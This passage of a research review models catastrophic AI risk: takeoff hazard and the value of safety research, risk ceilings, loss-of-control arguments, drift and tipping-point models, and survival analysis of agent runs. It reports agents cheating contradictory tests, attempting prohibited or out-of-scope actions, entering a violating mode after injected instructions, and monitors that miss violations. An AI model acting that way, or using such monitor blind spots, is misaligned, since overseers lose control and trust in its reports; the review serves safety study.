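ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption for safety, and γ (greater than 1) measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. They assume that β is greater than 1, so with γ = 2 the threshold is above 2. But they warn that the model favours this result by letting one precaution cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases may work like that, whereas protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself does not.

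### Gan's model of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models the AI Futures Project's takeoff and quantifies the benefit of extra time. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end.

At full speed, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the amount used for capability research doubles the speed of progress. Because the models also help with the research, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast by the end as at the start. As a result, the company needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three for the second.

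Safety research produces a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every hazard by e^(−S):

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Because S accumulates, what researchers learn about today's model also protects people from later, stronger ones. Adding 0.693 to S halves all hazards from then on. The returns to computing power diminish steeply. If the company moved all its computing power into safety research, twenty times the usual share, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

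Gan then chooses h and k so that the full-speed takeoff has a cumulative hazard of ln 4, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. Three quarters of the total comes in the second half of the capability range, which means the last three months. The hazard rate is only 0.0047 a month when the takeoff begins, but it has reached 1.20 a month by the time the takeoff is complete. (A hazard rate can exceed 1; if it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.)

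The remaining input is how productive safety research is. Gan derives it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a system of independent risk assessments and government limits could lower the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan models this system as a 12-month pause at the start, followed by the usual takeoff. A probability of 40% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018 because the first model keeps running, so the knowledge gained must reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493. To achieve this, a month of research at the usual share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The 8.3% figure is only as reliable as the two judgements and the choice to represent a whole system of regulation as a pause.

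Applying this rate of learning to the half-speed path reverses the earlier result. With Gan's curves for capability and hazard, halving the speed lowers the probability from 75% to about 43%, whereas without learning it raises it to 87.5%. Slowing down would leave the probability unchanged if learning removed about 2.6% of later hazard per month, less than a third of the fitted rate. Learning has such a large effect because most of the hazard comes near the end, when the developer on the slow path has had more than 15 extra months of research.

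Gan also gives a formula for the value of pausing briefly at any point and then continuing as before:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard per month of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, with the usual share for safety, a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Pausing starts to increase hazard at month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains. A later pause can be better than an earlier one. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of early knowledge loses its use along the way, the best time for a year's pause is month 9.2.

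The case for delay depends on both learning and danger that rises with capability. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan describes a case with no step hazard, the same state hazard at every level of capability and a constant rate of learning. Slower progress then only adds exposure, because the knowledge gained isn't needed to protect against a more dangerous system later.

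### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to slow AI development. The one it considers ideal, if done well, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's activities are, and the government would require each company to stay below, for example, 1% existential risk per month. The project also estimates that if American development halted, China would need about a year to catch up. A government might therefore want to promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress, and Gan tests whether it can keep both promises.

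Gan's test caps the hazard rate for the whole industry at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. It also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2 divided by 30) as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

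This minimum is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the more capable models. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy and finds "learn-then-replay", in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. If the rest goes into safety research, the company keeps both promises whenever productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would succeed.

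| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling from month 13 at the fitted value | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
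| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The percentages in the last column make the policies look less burdensome than they would feel at the time. Under the policy in the second row, customers receive nothing for two and a half years. That policy's probability of catastrophe rises to 8% if productivity is only 0.69.

The ceiling alone does not keep the total risk low. If the hazard rate stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than in the full-speed takeoff. The policies in the table do much better because their hazard rate is far below the ceiling most of the time.

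Gan says these numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates. Some results depend on them less than others. Many forecasters put the danger well below 75%, and Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, 10% and 5%. The required productivity doesn't change, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the hazard. With a 36-month takeoff, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the policy of putting all spare computing power into safety reduces five-year services by 43%.

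The most important factor is how much safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. If the research achieves nothing, some rules meant to slow AI down increase the risk. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, this stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and, under that assumption, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another proposal would limit companies to older models for AI research. It raises the probability by 16.8 points because it adds time late in the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous.

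An early pause is an exception in Gan's model, where a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves faster through the levels with high state hazard. This result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If step hazard rises more steeply, as it does with an exponent above 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the faster progress after the pause could add more risk than it removes.

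The test also leaves out competitors, except as the reason for the deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling then lowers the leading country's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the worldwide probability of one, because the leader slows down late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Competition within one country also raises the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, again with a 75% probability of catastrophe, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint benefit would extend the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the probability to 4.1%.

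### Does lasting danger always end in catastrophe?

Gan stops counting hazard when the takeoff is complete, assuming that an AI still under control by then could help align its successors. The estimated chance of survival depends heavily on this assumption. At the end of the full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month. If it continued after that, with safety research still reducing it by 8.3% a month, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard, and the chance of survival would be less than one in a thousand.

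In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect a persistent danger of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a malfunction. Malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

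They give no probabilities, but the argument resembles a familiar mathematical one, that if something can go wrong every year, it eventually will. This is true if the hazard rate is constant, but it need not be true if the rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that long-run survival is possible if and only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. The table compares four hazard rates that all begin at 1% a year.

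| Yearly hazard | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe ever | Time until catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Certain | 69 years |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2% | Never |
| Halves every year until it reaches 0.01%, then stays there | 2.9% | Certain | About 6,700 years |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% …) | 5.1% | Certain | About 10³⁰ years |

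In the second row, the yearly hazards are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. The danger never disappears, yet humanity has a 98% chance of surviving it forever. In the fourth row the hazard also falls towards zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t^κ has a finite total only if κ is greater than 1.

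The fourth row also shows that "certain" may mean little, since 10³⁰ years is vastly longer than the age of the universe. In practice, how low the hazard gets in the next century or two matters more than whether it eventually reaches zero.

This makes the argument about the state of vulnerability weaker as a prediction of catastrophe, although Stix and colleagues claim only that a threat will arise. If there is a 1% chance of a threat each year and one threat in a hundred leads to an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one threat within 500 years is 99.3%, but the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is only 4.9%. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction.

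Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same mathematics to argue that if technology stopped at its present level, the hazard rate would stay constant and a catastrophe would be inevitable. This follows in their model because safety improves only when technology advances or society grows richer. It does not follow in Gan's model, which separates safety knowledge from capability. If development stopped for good at the start of the takeoff while safety research continued at its usual rate, the hazard would begin at 0.00235 a month and shrink by 8.3% every month. The total over all future time would be 0.027, which gives a 2.7% probability of catastrophe. That calculation leaves out every danger except AI and assumes that researchers never run out of things to learn. But it shows that the disagreement about stopping is about how far people can make an AI system safer without making AI more capable.

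Stix and colleagues propose to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, restricted permissions and emergency plans. These measures must keep improving to work forever, because fixed precautions that leave even a small constant hazard put society in the third row of the table. They must also keep up with exposure. If the total hazard starts at 1% a year, and each AI system's hazard halves every year while the number of systems doubles, the total stays at 1% a year and the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 63%.

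## How can drift toward a point of no return be modelled?

A dynamical model is meant to explain why a system's danger grows, by deriving the hazard rate from the system's current state and how that state changes. A hazard rate that doubles every quarter describes the growth without explaining it.

A model of drift starts with a state, a number or short list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For an AI agent, the state might include how many permissions it has and how much of its work nobody checks. A rule determines how the state tends to change, and random disturbances push it off that course. The modeller then defines a safe region, the set of acceptable states.

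Some exits from the safe region are recoverable, as when an agent exceeds its spending limit and then goes back below it. Others lead to an absorbing state, one the system cannot leave, such as an irreversible catastrophe. (Society could still leave the "state of vulnerability" that Stix and colleagues describe, so that state is not absorbing.) The first-passage time is the time at which the system's state first crosses a given limit. Risk is then the probability that this happens within the assessment period, together with the harm that follows.

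### A random walk with drift

Suppose an agent's state is a single number, 10 units below a limit that it must never cross. The number drifts towards the limit by an average of 0.5 units a month. It also moves at random, typically by 2 units in one month but only 4 units in four months, because random steps partly cancel. Engineers would describe this noise as 2 units per square root of a month.

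The probability of crossing the limit within a time T has an exact formula, which Nagaraj and Lee also use in their model of AI agents:

P = Φ((νT − g)/(s√T)) + e^(2νg/s²) × Φ((−νT − g)/(s√T))

In this formula, g is the distance to the limit, ν is the drift, s is the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the probability that the walk is beyond the limit at time T. The second is the probability that it crossed the limit earlier but has returned by time T.

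| Time | Probability of having crossed | The same without drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0002% | 0.00006% |
| 2 months | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| 3 months | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| 12 months | 41% | 15% |
| 24 months | 73% | 31% |

The probability of crossing the limit is about 2 in a million in the first month and 41% within a year. Multiplying the first month's figure by twelve would underestimate the yearly probability by a factor of more than 17,000. Projecting the average path would wrongly suggest no risk in the first year, because drift alone takes 20 months to reach the limit. Checking such agents only once, at the end of the year, would find 28% beyond the limit and miss the 13% that had crossed it and come back, though no agent could come back from a true point of no return.

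A clean first month is therefore almost worthless as evidence, because it is practically certain even if the agent is drifting towards the limit. The agent's current distance from the limit is much more informative. Two agents may both have clean records, but one that is 3 units from the limit has a 19% chance of crossing it in the next month, while one that is still 10 units away has a chance of 2 in a million.

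Even an observer who can see the exact position will struggle to estimate the drift. After a year, the standard error of the estimate is 0.58 units a month, which is larger than the drift itself. Reducing it to 0.25 would take more than five years, and few AI systems stay the same for anything close to that long. Taking readings more often would not help, because only the total change in position carries information about the drift.

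The walk's hazard rate also changes over time, even though the drift is constant. It rises from almost zero to a peak of about 6.9% a month around the end of the first year, then falls slowly towards 3.1% because the agents that survive longest are mostly those that happened to move away from the limit.

### Stable states and escape by chance

The random walk has nothing that pulls the agent back, but many real systems do, because people correct mistakes, revoke permissions or restore backups. The usual picture is a ball in a valley. The bottom is a stable state, since the ball rolls back after a small push, and the ridge beside it is a barrier. With steady random pushes, the ball will eventually get over the ridge by chance.

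In 1940, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long this takes on average:

expected escape time ≈ C × e^(ΔU/D)

Here ΔU is the height of the barrier, D is the intensity of the noise, and C depends on the shapes of the valley and the ridge. The expected escape time grows exponentially with ΔU/D. In a standard example from *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026), the barrier is 0.25, the noise amplitude is 0.5 (so D is 0.125), and the expected escape time is about 33 time units. Halving the noise amplitude raises the escape time to about 13,000 units.

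The formula is accurate only if the noise is weak compared with the barrier, as *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) notes. Its sensitivity to the ratio of barrier to noise is a bigger problem for risk assessment. If an assessor puts the ratio at 20 and the true value is 16, the estimated escape time is 55 times too long. The danger can also rise while the stable state remains stable. *Phase Transitions Without Instability* (2025) describes a system whose escape rate is too low for anyone ever to see an escape, but interactions within the system can amplify the noise and increase the rate by many orders of magnitude.

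Researchers can measure the barrier directly in language models. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sometimes gets stuck repeating the same phrase. The model scores every candidate for the next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the top-scoring candidate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the loop as a valley, the score gap between the repeated word and its closest rival as the barrier, and temperature as the noise. With a gap of 5 and one close rival, the chance of escaping the loop at each step is about 1 in 150 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5.

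In twelve real loops, the escape probabilities followed this exponential law closely, with fitted barriers 5–12% above the measured gaps. Farid also found that the barrier grows as the loop repeats and then levels off. It grows because each repetition raises the model's confidence in the next. Escape from a repetition loop is desirable, but the same mathematics describes an agent that escapes from a safe state, or one that becomes harder to dislodge from a bad state the longer it stays there.

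### Tipping points and their warning signs

A valley can also become shallower until it disappears. The point at which it disappears is a tipping point, and beyond it the ball rolls away even without a push. The simplest mathematical example, the fold, is a landscape with height

V(x) = x³ − αx

where x is the state and α is a condition that changes slowly. For positive α there is a valley at x = √(α/3) and a ridge at x = −√(α/3). As α falls to zero, the valley and the ridge meet and vanish.

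Before this happens, the sides of the valley become less steep, so the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The recovery rate is the λ in Vogel and Langendörfer's formula. Slower recovery lets disturbances pile up, so the state varies more and successive readings become more alike. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) lists rising variance, rising correlation and slower recovery among the usual early-warning signs. The table applies the standard approximations to the fold, with a noise intensity of 0.25.

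| α | Recovery rate | Variance | Barrier | Expected escape time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.04 | 4 | 9.3 million |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 420 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 15 |

The bottom right figure is approximate, because the barrier is only twice the noise intensity. Even so, the variance only doubles while the expected escape time falls by a factor of about 600,000. An observer who waits for a clear rise in variance may be too late, even though the tipping point itself is still some way off. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) calls this a "race against the clock". It also shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

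Other transitions give no such warning, because the valley does not have to become shallower first. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) distinguishes them by cause: a random fluctuation can carry the system out of an unchanged valley, a single large shock can do the same, or conditions can change so fast that the system fails to keep up with a valley that still exists.

The observer may also be measuring the wrong thing. The measurement has to reflect the part of the system that is losing stability, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026). The same review warns of false alarms, because variance and correlation can both rise merely when the disturbances change. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) found that when one system tips another, there is sometimes a warning for the first but none for the second.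 It adds that researchers can find accurate signals of past transitions by choosing the measurement or threshold to fit, but these signals may miss future transitions or raise false alarms. The record in practice is mixed at best. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a failure to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. Hive temperature is much easier to measure than anything comparable in an AI system.

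These signs would suit an AI system whose surroundings change gradually, such as an agent whose operators take a little longer each month to correct its mistakes. They are a poor fit for software updates, because the landscape changes suddenly when a developer replaces the model or grants access to payments, and how quickly the old version recovered is weak evidence about the new one.

### Nagaraj and Lee's hidden switch and irreversible jump

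Nagaraj and Lee's model combines gradual drift with sudden loss. It represents an agent's state with two or three numbers. For a programming agent, they suggest the rate of destructive operations, how far the agent strays beyond its task, and the reach of its privileges. Each number fluctuates randomly but tends to return to a normal level, and the safe region is defined by a limit on each number.

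In the model, the agent is also in one of two hidden modes, intended or violating. It might enter the violating mode after reading malicious instructions in a document, and a steady drift then pushes the state towards a limit. Monitors take noisy readings at intervals, and when the readings make a violation seem likely enough, a controller restricts the agent or undoes its work. Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitoring what the agent attempts, such as the orders it drafts, because a controller that holds the state near normal also hides the evidence of a violation.

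The controller's success depends on how quickly the monitors detect a violation. In the paper's example, a trading agent is 2 units below its borrowing limit, and a violation pushes it 0.1 units closer every second, so it reaches the limit in about 20 seconds. The monitors need about 35 readings to be confident enough to act. At ten readings per second, they detect the violation in 3.5 seconds, when the agent has covered less than a fifth of the distance to the limit. Detection would take about 35 seconds at one reading per second and more than 17 minutes at one reading every 30 seconds, so both rates are too slow.

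Adding monitors helps less if they share a weakness. If the errors of every pair of monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging more monitors can never reduce the error variance below half that of a single monitor. All the monitors may also miss some violations. For example, if every monitor counts destructive operations but none records their targets, an agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main copy of the code without changing any reading.

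The irreversible jump, by contrast, represents an instantaneous act, such as sending a payment or overwriting a codebase's history. It occurs at random with a constant hazard rate Λ, so its probability within time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). Nagaraj and Lee's finding that monitoring and intervention cannot lower the risk of an irreversible catastrophe concerns this jump.

The finding follows from the assumption that the controller affects neither Λ nor the hidden switch. If the controller cannot change the hazard rate, it cannot change the probability either, and the proof takes only a few lines. The probability was also the same under every policy in simulations, but this was guaranteed because the time of the jump was drawn independently of the controller.

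The assumption is very strong, because the interventions in the model include halting the agent. Taken literally, it implies that an agent is just as likely to send the payment after its operator has switched it off. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the jump, and that the controller learns of the jump only when it happens. That is a good answer for jumps that come without warning, but a weaker one if the violating mode tends to come first. Suppose that irreversible acts have a hazard rate of 10% a month in the violating mode and are otherwise impossible. The probability of an irreversible act is then about 0.3% if monitors detect the violation and halt the agent within a day, and 9.5% if nobody notices for a month.

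Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a confirmation step or a delay before a payment becomes final would give the controller time to act, but they classify such measures as prevention because these change what the agent can do. If every measure that lowers the hazard rate counts as prevention, then by definition only prevention lowers it. Their practical advice still holds: a trading firm blocks oversized orders before they reach the exchange because faster monitoring cannot reverse a completed trade.

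### Perrier's fold

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies tipping points to AI more directly. In its model, a parameter α fluctuates at random. Below a threshold, the AI system has a stable, safe state near zero. Above it, that state disappears or becomes unstable, the system jumps far from zero, and the size of the loss depends on the distance. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then essentially the chance that α crosses the threshold.

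The working example, the fold V = x³ − αx, does not fit the premise, which puts the safe state below the threshold. The fold has a stable state only when α is above zero, because a stable state requires the slope, 3x² − α, to be zero, which is impossible when α is negative.

The size of the jump is wrong too. The stable state lies at √(α/3), so it is at 1 when α is 3, at 0.1 when α is 0.03, and at zero at the threshold. Perrier gives this square-root law, but the proof of the main theorem contradicts it by assuming that the displacement grows without limit as α comes down to the threshold.

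Reversing the sign, so that V = x³ + αx, makes the premise correct, because the valley then disappears as α rises through zero and the state runs away without limit. It does so however small the excess is, so the square-root law no longer determines the size of the loss. Instead, α determines the time available. Just past the threshold, the state lingers near where the valley used to be, which Farid calls a "ghost". The full passage takes π/√(3α), or about 10 time units when α is 0.03 and about 1 when α is 3. Someone who notices a slight excess could therefore still bring α back down before the state has gone too far.

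The theorem also has an inconsistency that does not depend on the fold. It equates the chance of a loss greater than y with the chance that α exceeds the threshold by some margin, and that margin shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an arbitrarily large loss would then approach the chance of crossing the threshold at all. But the theorem also gives the losses a Pareto-like distribution, in which the chance of exceeding y falls to zero as y grows.

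If large losses never happen below the threshold, their probability cannot exceed the probability of crossing it. This simpler claim does hold, and it would be a good reason to keep α well below the threshold, but nobody knows what α represents. Perrier mentions computing power, the degree of agency and the intensity of attacks as candidates and calls the question open.

### Stability and safety

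Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, would like to prove that an AI system is stable. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out that some AI research calls a model stable if it still works when its data change, while control engineering uses stability to describe the behaviour of systems that evolve over time. They argue that the first meaning is too narrow for AI systems with internal dynamics, and propose general definitions that engineers could adapt to each class of system.

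*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the features of AI agents in terms of control theory. Memory adds to the agent's internal state and may cause drift if it can grow without limit. Choosing new tools changes the structure of the system, and revising a goal changes what the system is trying to achieve. Standard methods can prove that each of the main mechanisms is stable on its own, usually provided that changes are slow or infrequent. These proofs offer only modest reassurance because many agents use several of the mechanisms at once.

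A system can be stable with goals other than the intended ones, so a proof of stability shows only that its goals will stay where they are. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) models a group of agents whose goals respond to both oversight and rewards. Their average goal settles at a distance from the intended one, equal to the diversity of the agents' goals times the pull of the rewards, divided by the strength of oversight. Doubling the oversight halves this distance but never removes it, while rewarding exactly the intended behaviour removes it entirely.

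*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines the safe set as every state from which some course of action can still keep the agent safe, which is closer to what a safety assessor needs. The point of no return is the edge of this set. It usually lies some way before the harm itself, just as a car can be too close to a cliff to brake in time. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, detection and reaction together take 3.55 seconds, so a violation that begins less than about 0.36 units from the limit will probably cross it before the controller acts.

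### What is the state?

The main objection to all these models is that nobody has agreed what the state is or how to measure it. Nagaraj and Lee follow two or three levels of risky behaviour, Perrier suggests a degree of misalignment, and Vogel and Langendörfer treat risk itself as the state. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses an alignment share between 0 and 1 that decays exponentially if people stop verifying the AI's work. Banerjee and Raju use hidden risk levels for the data, hardware and models, which their method infers from behaviour, and they acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each contributes. A modeller who can choose the state this freely can get almost any trajectory. The exponential in Kramers' formula makes this worse, because a modest error in the barrier or the noise can change the answer a thousandfold.

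A state in a model of drift only has to predict a specified event, rather than danger in general, from information available beforehand, and researchers can test whether it does. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines an agent's state by the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It combines these into five levels, from "safe" to "violated", and treats the last as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. It then estimates the probability of moving from each level to every other at the next step, using 285 of 357 recorded runs of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

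The chance of a violation depended heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a point of no return if the chance exceeds 85%. This definition is weaker than the one based on the safe set, because it only predicts what the agent will usually do. An operator can still prevent the leak after that point by blocking the outgoing email.

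They also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from the model's design, in which violation is the only absorbing state (one the agent can never leave) and every other level has some chance of leading to it. Real tasks end, and in debugging only 2 of 67 runs included a violation. If the model had "task finished" as a second absorbing state, an eventual violation would no longer be certain.

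If a state is complete, knowing the system's earlier history does not improve the forecast. Dhodapkar and Pishori's state was incomplete, since adding the previous level raised the accuracy of predicting the next one from 75% to 82%. A monitor based on the state was still useful. On 72 runs set aside for testing, it flagged 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. Adding the previous level to the monitor did not change these results. However, the labels were crude because they depended largely on which tools and files the agent used. An email could count as a leak even if the agent had carefully removed all personal data from it.

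This reply works for events that researchers can observe hundreds of times, such as data leaks and repetition loops. It does not work for slow social harm, which may have no single moment when a threshold is crossed, or for an irreversible loss of control, which nobody has observed. For loss of control, researchers could test a proposed state only against milder events, such as an agent evading its monitors, and would have to assume that these events occur on the way to catastrophe.

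## Can an agent's hazard rate be measured from its runs?

An evaluator can run an AI agent hundreds of times and count how often something goes wrong, without any theory of the agent's internal state. The methods come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Medical researchers and engineers use it to study patients and machine parts. For an agent, the unit is a run, meaning one full attempt at a task, and the evaluator measures exposure in attempts or in work done.

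### Counting attempts instead of runs

Evaluators usually give an agent a budget, such as 20 attempts, and end the run when the budget runs out. If the agent has done no harm by then, statisticians call the run censored, because nobody knows what would have happened next. It would be a mistake to count the run as safe, since the agent might have done harm on the 21st attempt, or to discard it, since 20 attempts without harm are evidence.

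Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times, with a limit of 20 attempts per run. In 11 runs the agent does something its operator has not permitted, in 66 it completes the task, and in 23 it reaches the limit. Together the runs contain 1,100 attempts. If the hazard rates are constant, the best estimates are 1% per attempt for a forbidden act (11 divided by 1,100) and 6% for completion.

The more obvious figure, 11% of runs, holds only for a budget of 20. With the same hazard rates, a forbidden act would occur in about 4% of runs with a budget of 5 and in 13.5% with a budget of 40. Two evaluators using different budgets could therefore correctly publish very different percentages for the same agent.

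If the hazard rate may vary during a run, the evaluator can estimate it separately for each attempt by dividing the number of events at that attempt by the number of runs still going. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes two 2026 studies in which Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung did this for long, multi-turn interactions with language models. They fitted survival curves to tens of thousands of runs of a delayed-gratification test, where the event was the first time an agent claimed its reward too early.

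These estimates are sound only if the evaluator fixes the limit in advance. If staff instead stop the runs that look suspicious, the remaining runs are safer than average, and the estimated hazard rate is too low.

### Three ways for a run to end

Once an agent completes its task, it can no longer do harm in that run. Completion and harm are therefore competing risks, meaning that only the one that happens first is observed. In Bouke's model, a run can end in three ways: the agent completes the task as permitted, stops safely (by declaring the task impossible or asking a person for help), or causes an effect outside the scope its operator approved. Otherwise the run continues until the budget runs out.

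Let c, g and u be the chances per attempt of completion, a safe stop and an out-of-scope effect, given that the run is still going, and let h be their sum. The cumulative incidence, F(K), is the probability of an out-of-scope effect within a budget of K attempts:

F(K) = Σ uₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁), added up from t = 1 to K

Each term is the chance that the run lasts until attempt t, multiplied by the chance of an out-of-scope effect at that attempt. If the hazards are constant, this simplifies to

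F(K) = (u/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With an unlimited budget, the probability that a run ends out of scope is u/h, the share of all endings that are out of scope. With a limited budget, it also depends on how quickly runs end. In Bouke's example with ten attempts and no safe stopping, u and c are equal, so half of all endings are out of scope. The probability is 9.2% if both rates are 1% per attempt and 44.6% if both are 10%, because more runs end within the budget at the higher rates.

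The largest budget that keeps the probability within a tolerance ε is

K = ln(1 − εh/u) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least u/h, any budget is acceptable. The table applies the formula to a tolerance of 5%.

| Situation | u | c | g | Largest budget | Probability with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| The task is impossible | 1% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
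| The environment blocks half of the out-of-scope attempts | 0.5% | 1% | 0 | 10 | 33% |
| The agent sometimes stops safely | 1% | 1% | 10% | 7 | 8.3% |
| The agent stops safely more often | 1% | 1% | 18% | No limit | 5% |

Safe stopping adds only two attempts to the budget in the fourth row, but it cuts the long-run probability from 50% to 8.3%. On an impossible task, an agent that can give up is much safer than one that keeps trying, even if both are equally likely to overstep on each attempt. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, shows how large the benefit might be. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. According to Bouke, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating rate on one set of these tasks from 54% to 9%. Stopping may not explain the whole drop, since the new option may also have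 made the model less inclined to cheat.

The formula assumes the hazards don't depend on the budget. An agent may behave differently with one attempt left than with fifty, so a limit calculated from short runs may be wrong for long ones.

### The agent's disposition and the environment's permissiveness

An out-of-scope effect requires an agent that tries and an environment that lets it succeed. Bouke therefore splits the hazard:

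u = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action, and b is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, for example, found that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in 41%. An evaluator who recorded only the successes would miss half of the runs in which the agent tried.

The split also helps explain results that seem to conflict. One experiment in Bouke's collection found no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs, whether the model reasoned briefly or at length. But in an OpenAI incident, out-of-scope activity increased with the amount of reasoning. Bouke suggests both could be true, because the experiment blocked the prohibited tools. Blocking them makes b zero, so the evaluator sees no violations however often the agent tries.

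Developers can lower a by training the agent, and operators can lower b by restricting its permissions. But Bouke warns against treating a as a fixed property of the agent and b as a fixed property of the environment. An agent may try more often when it sees an opportunity, and b depends on which action the agent chooses. Anyone who reports a measured value of a should therefore describe the test environment.

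Running many agents raises the risk further. If 20 agents each have a 5% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Copies of one model in a shared environment may not be independent, and the chance could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

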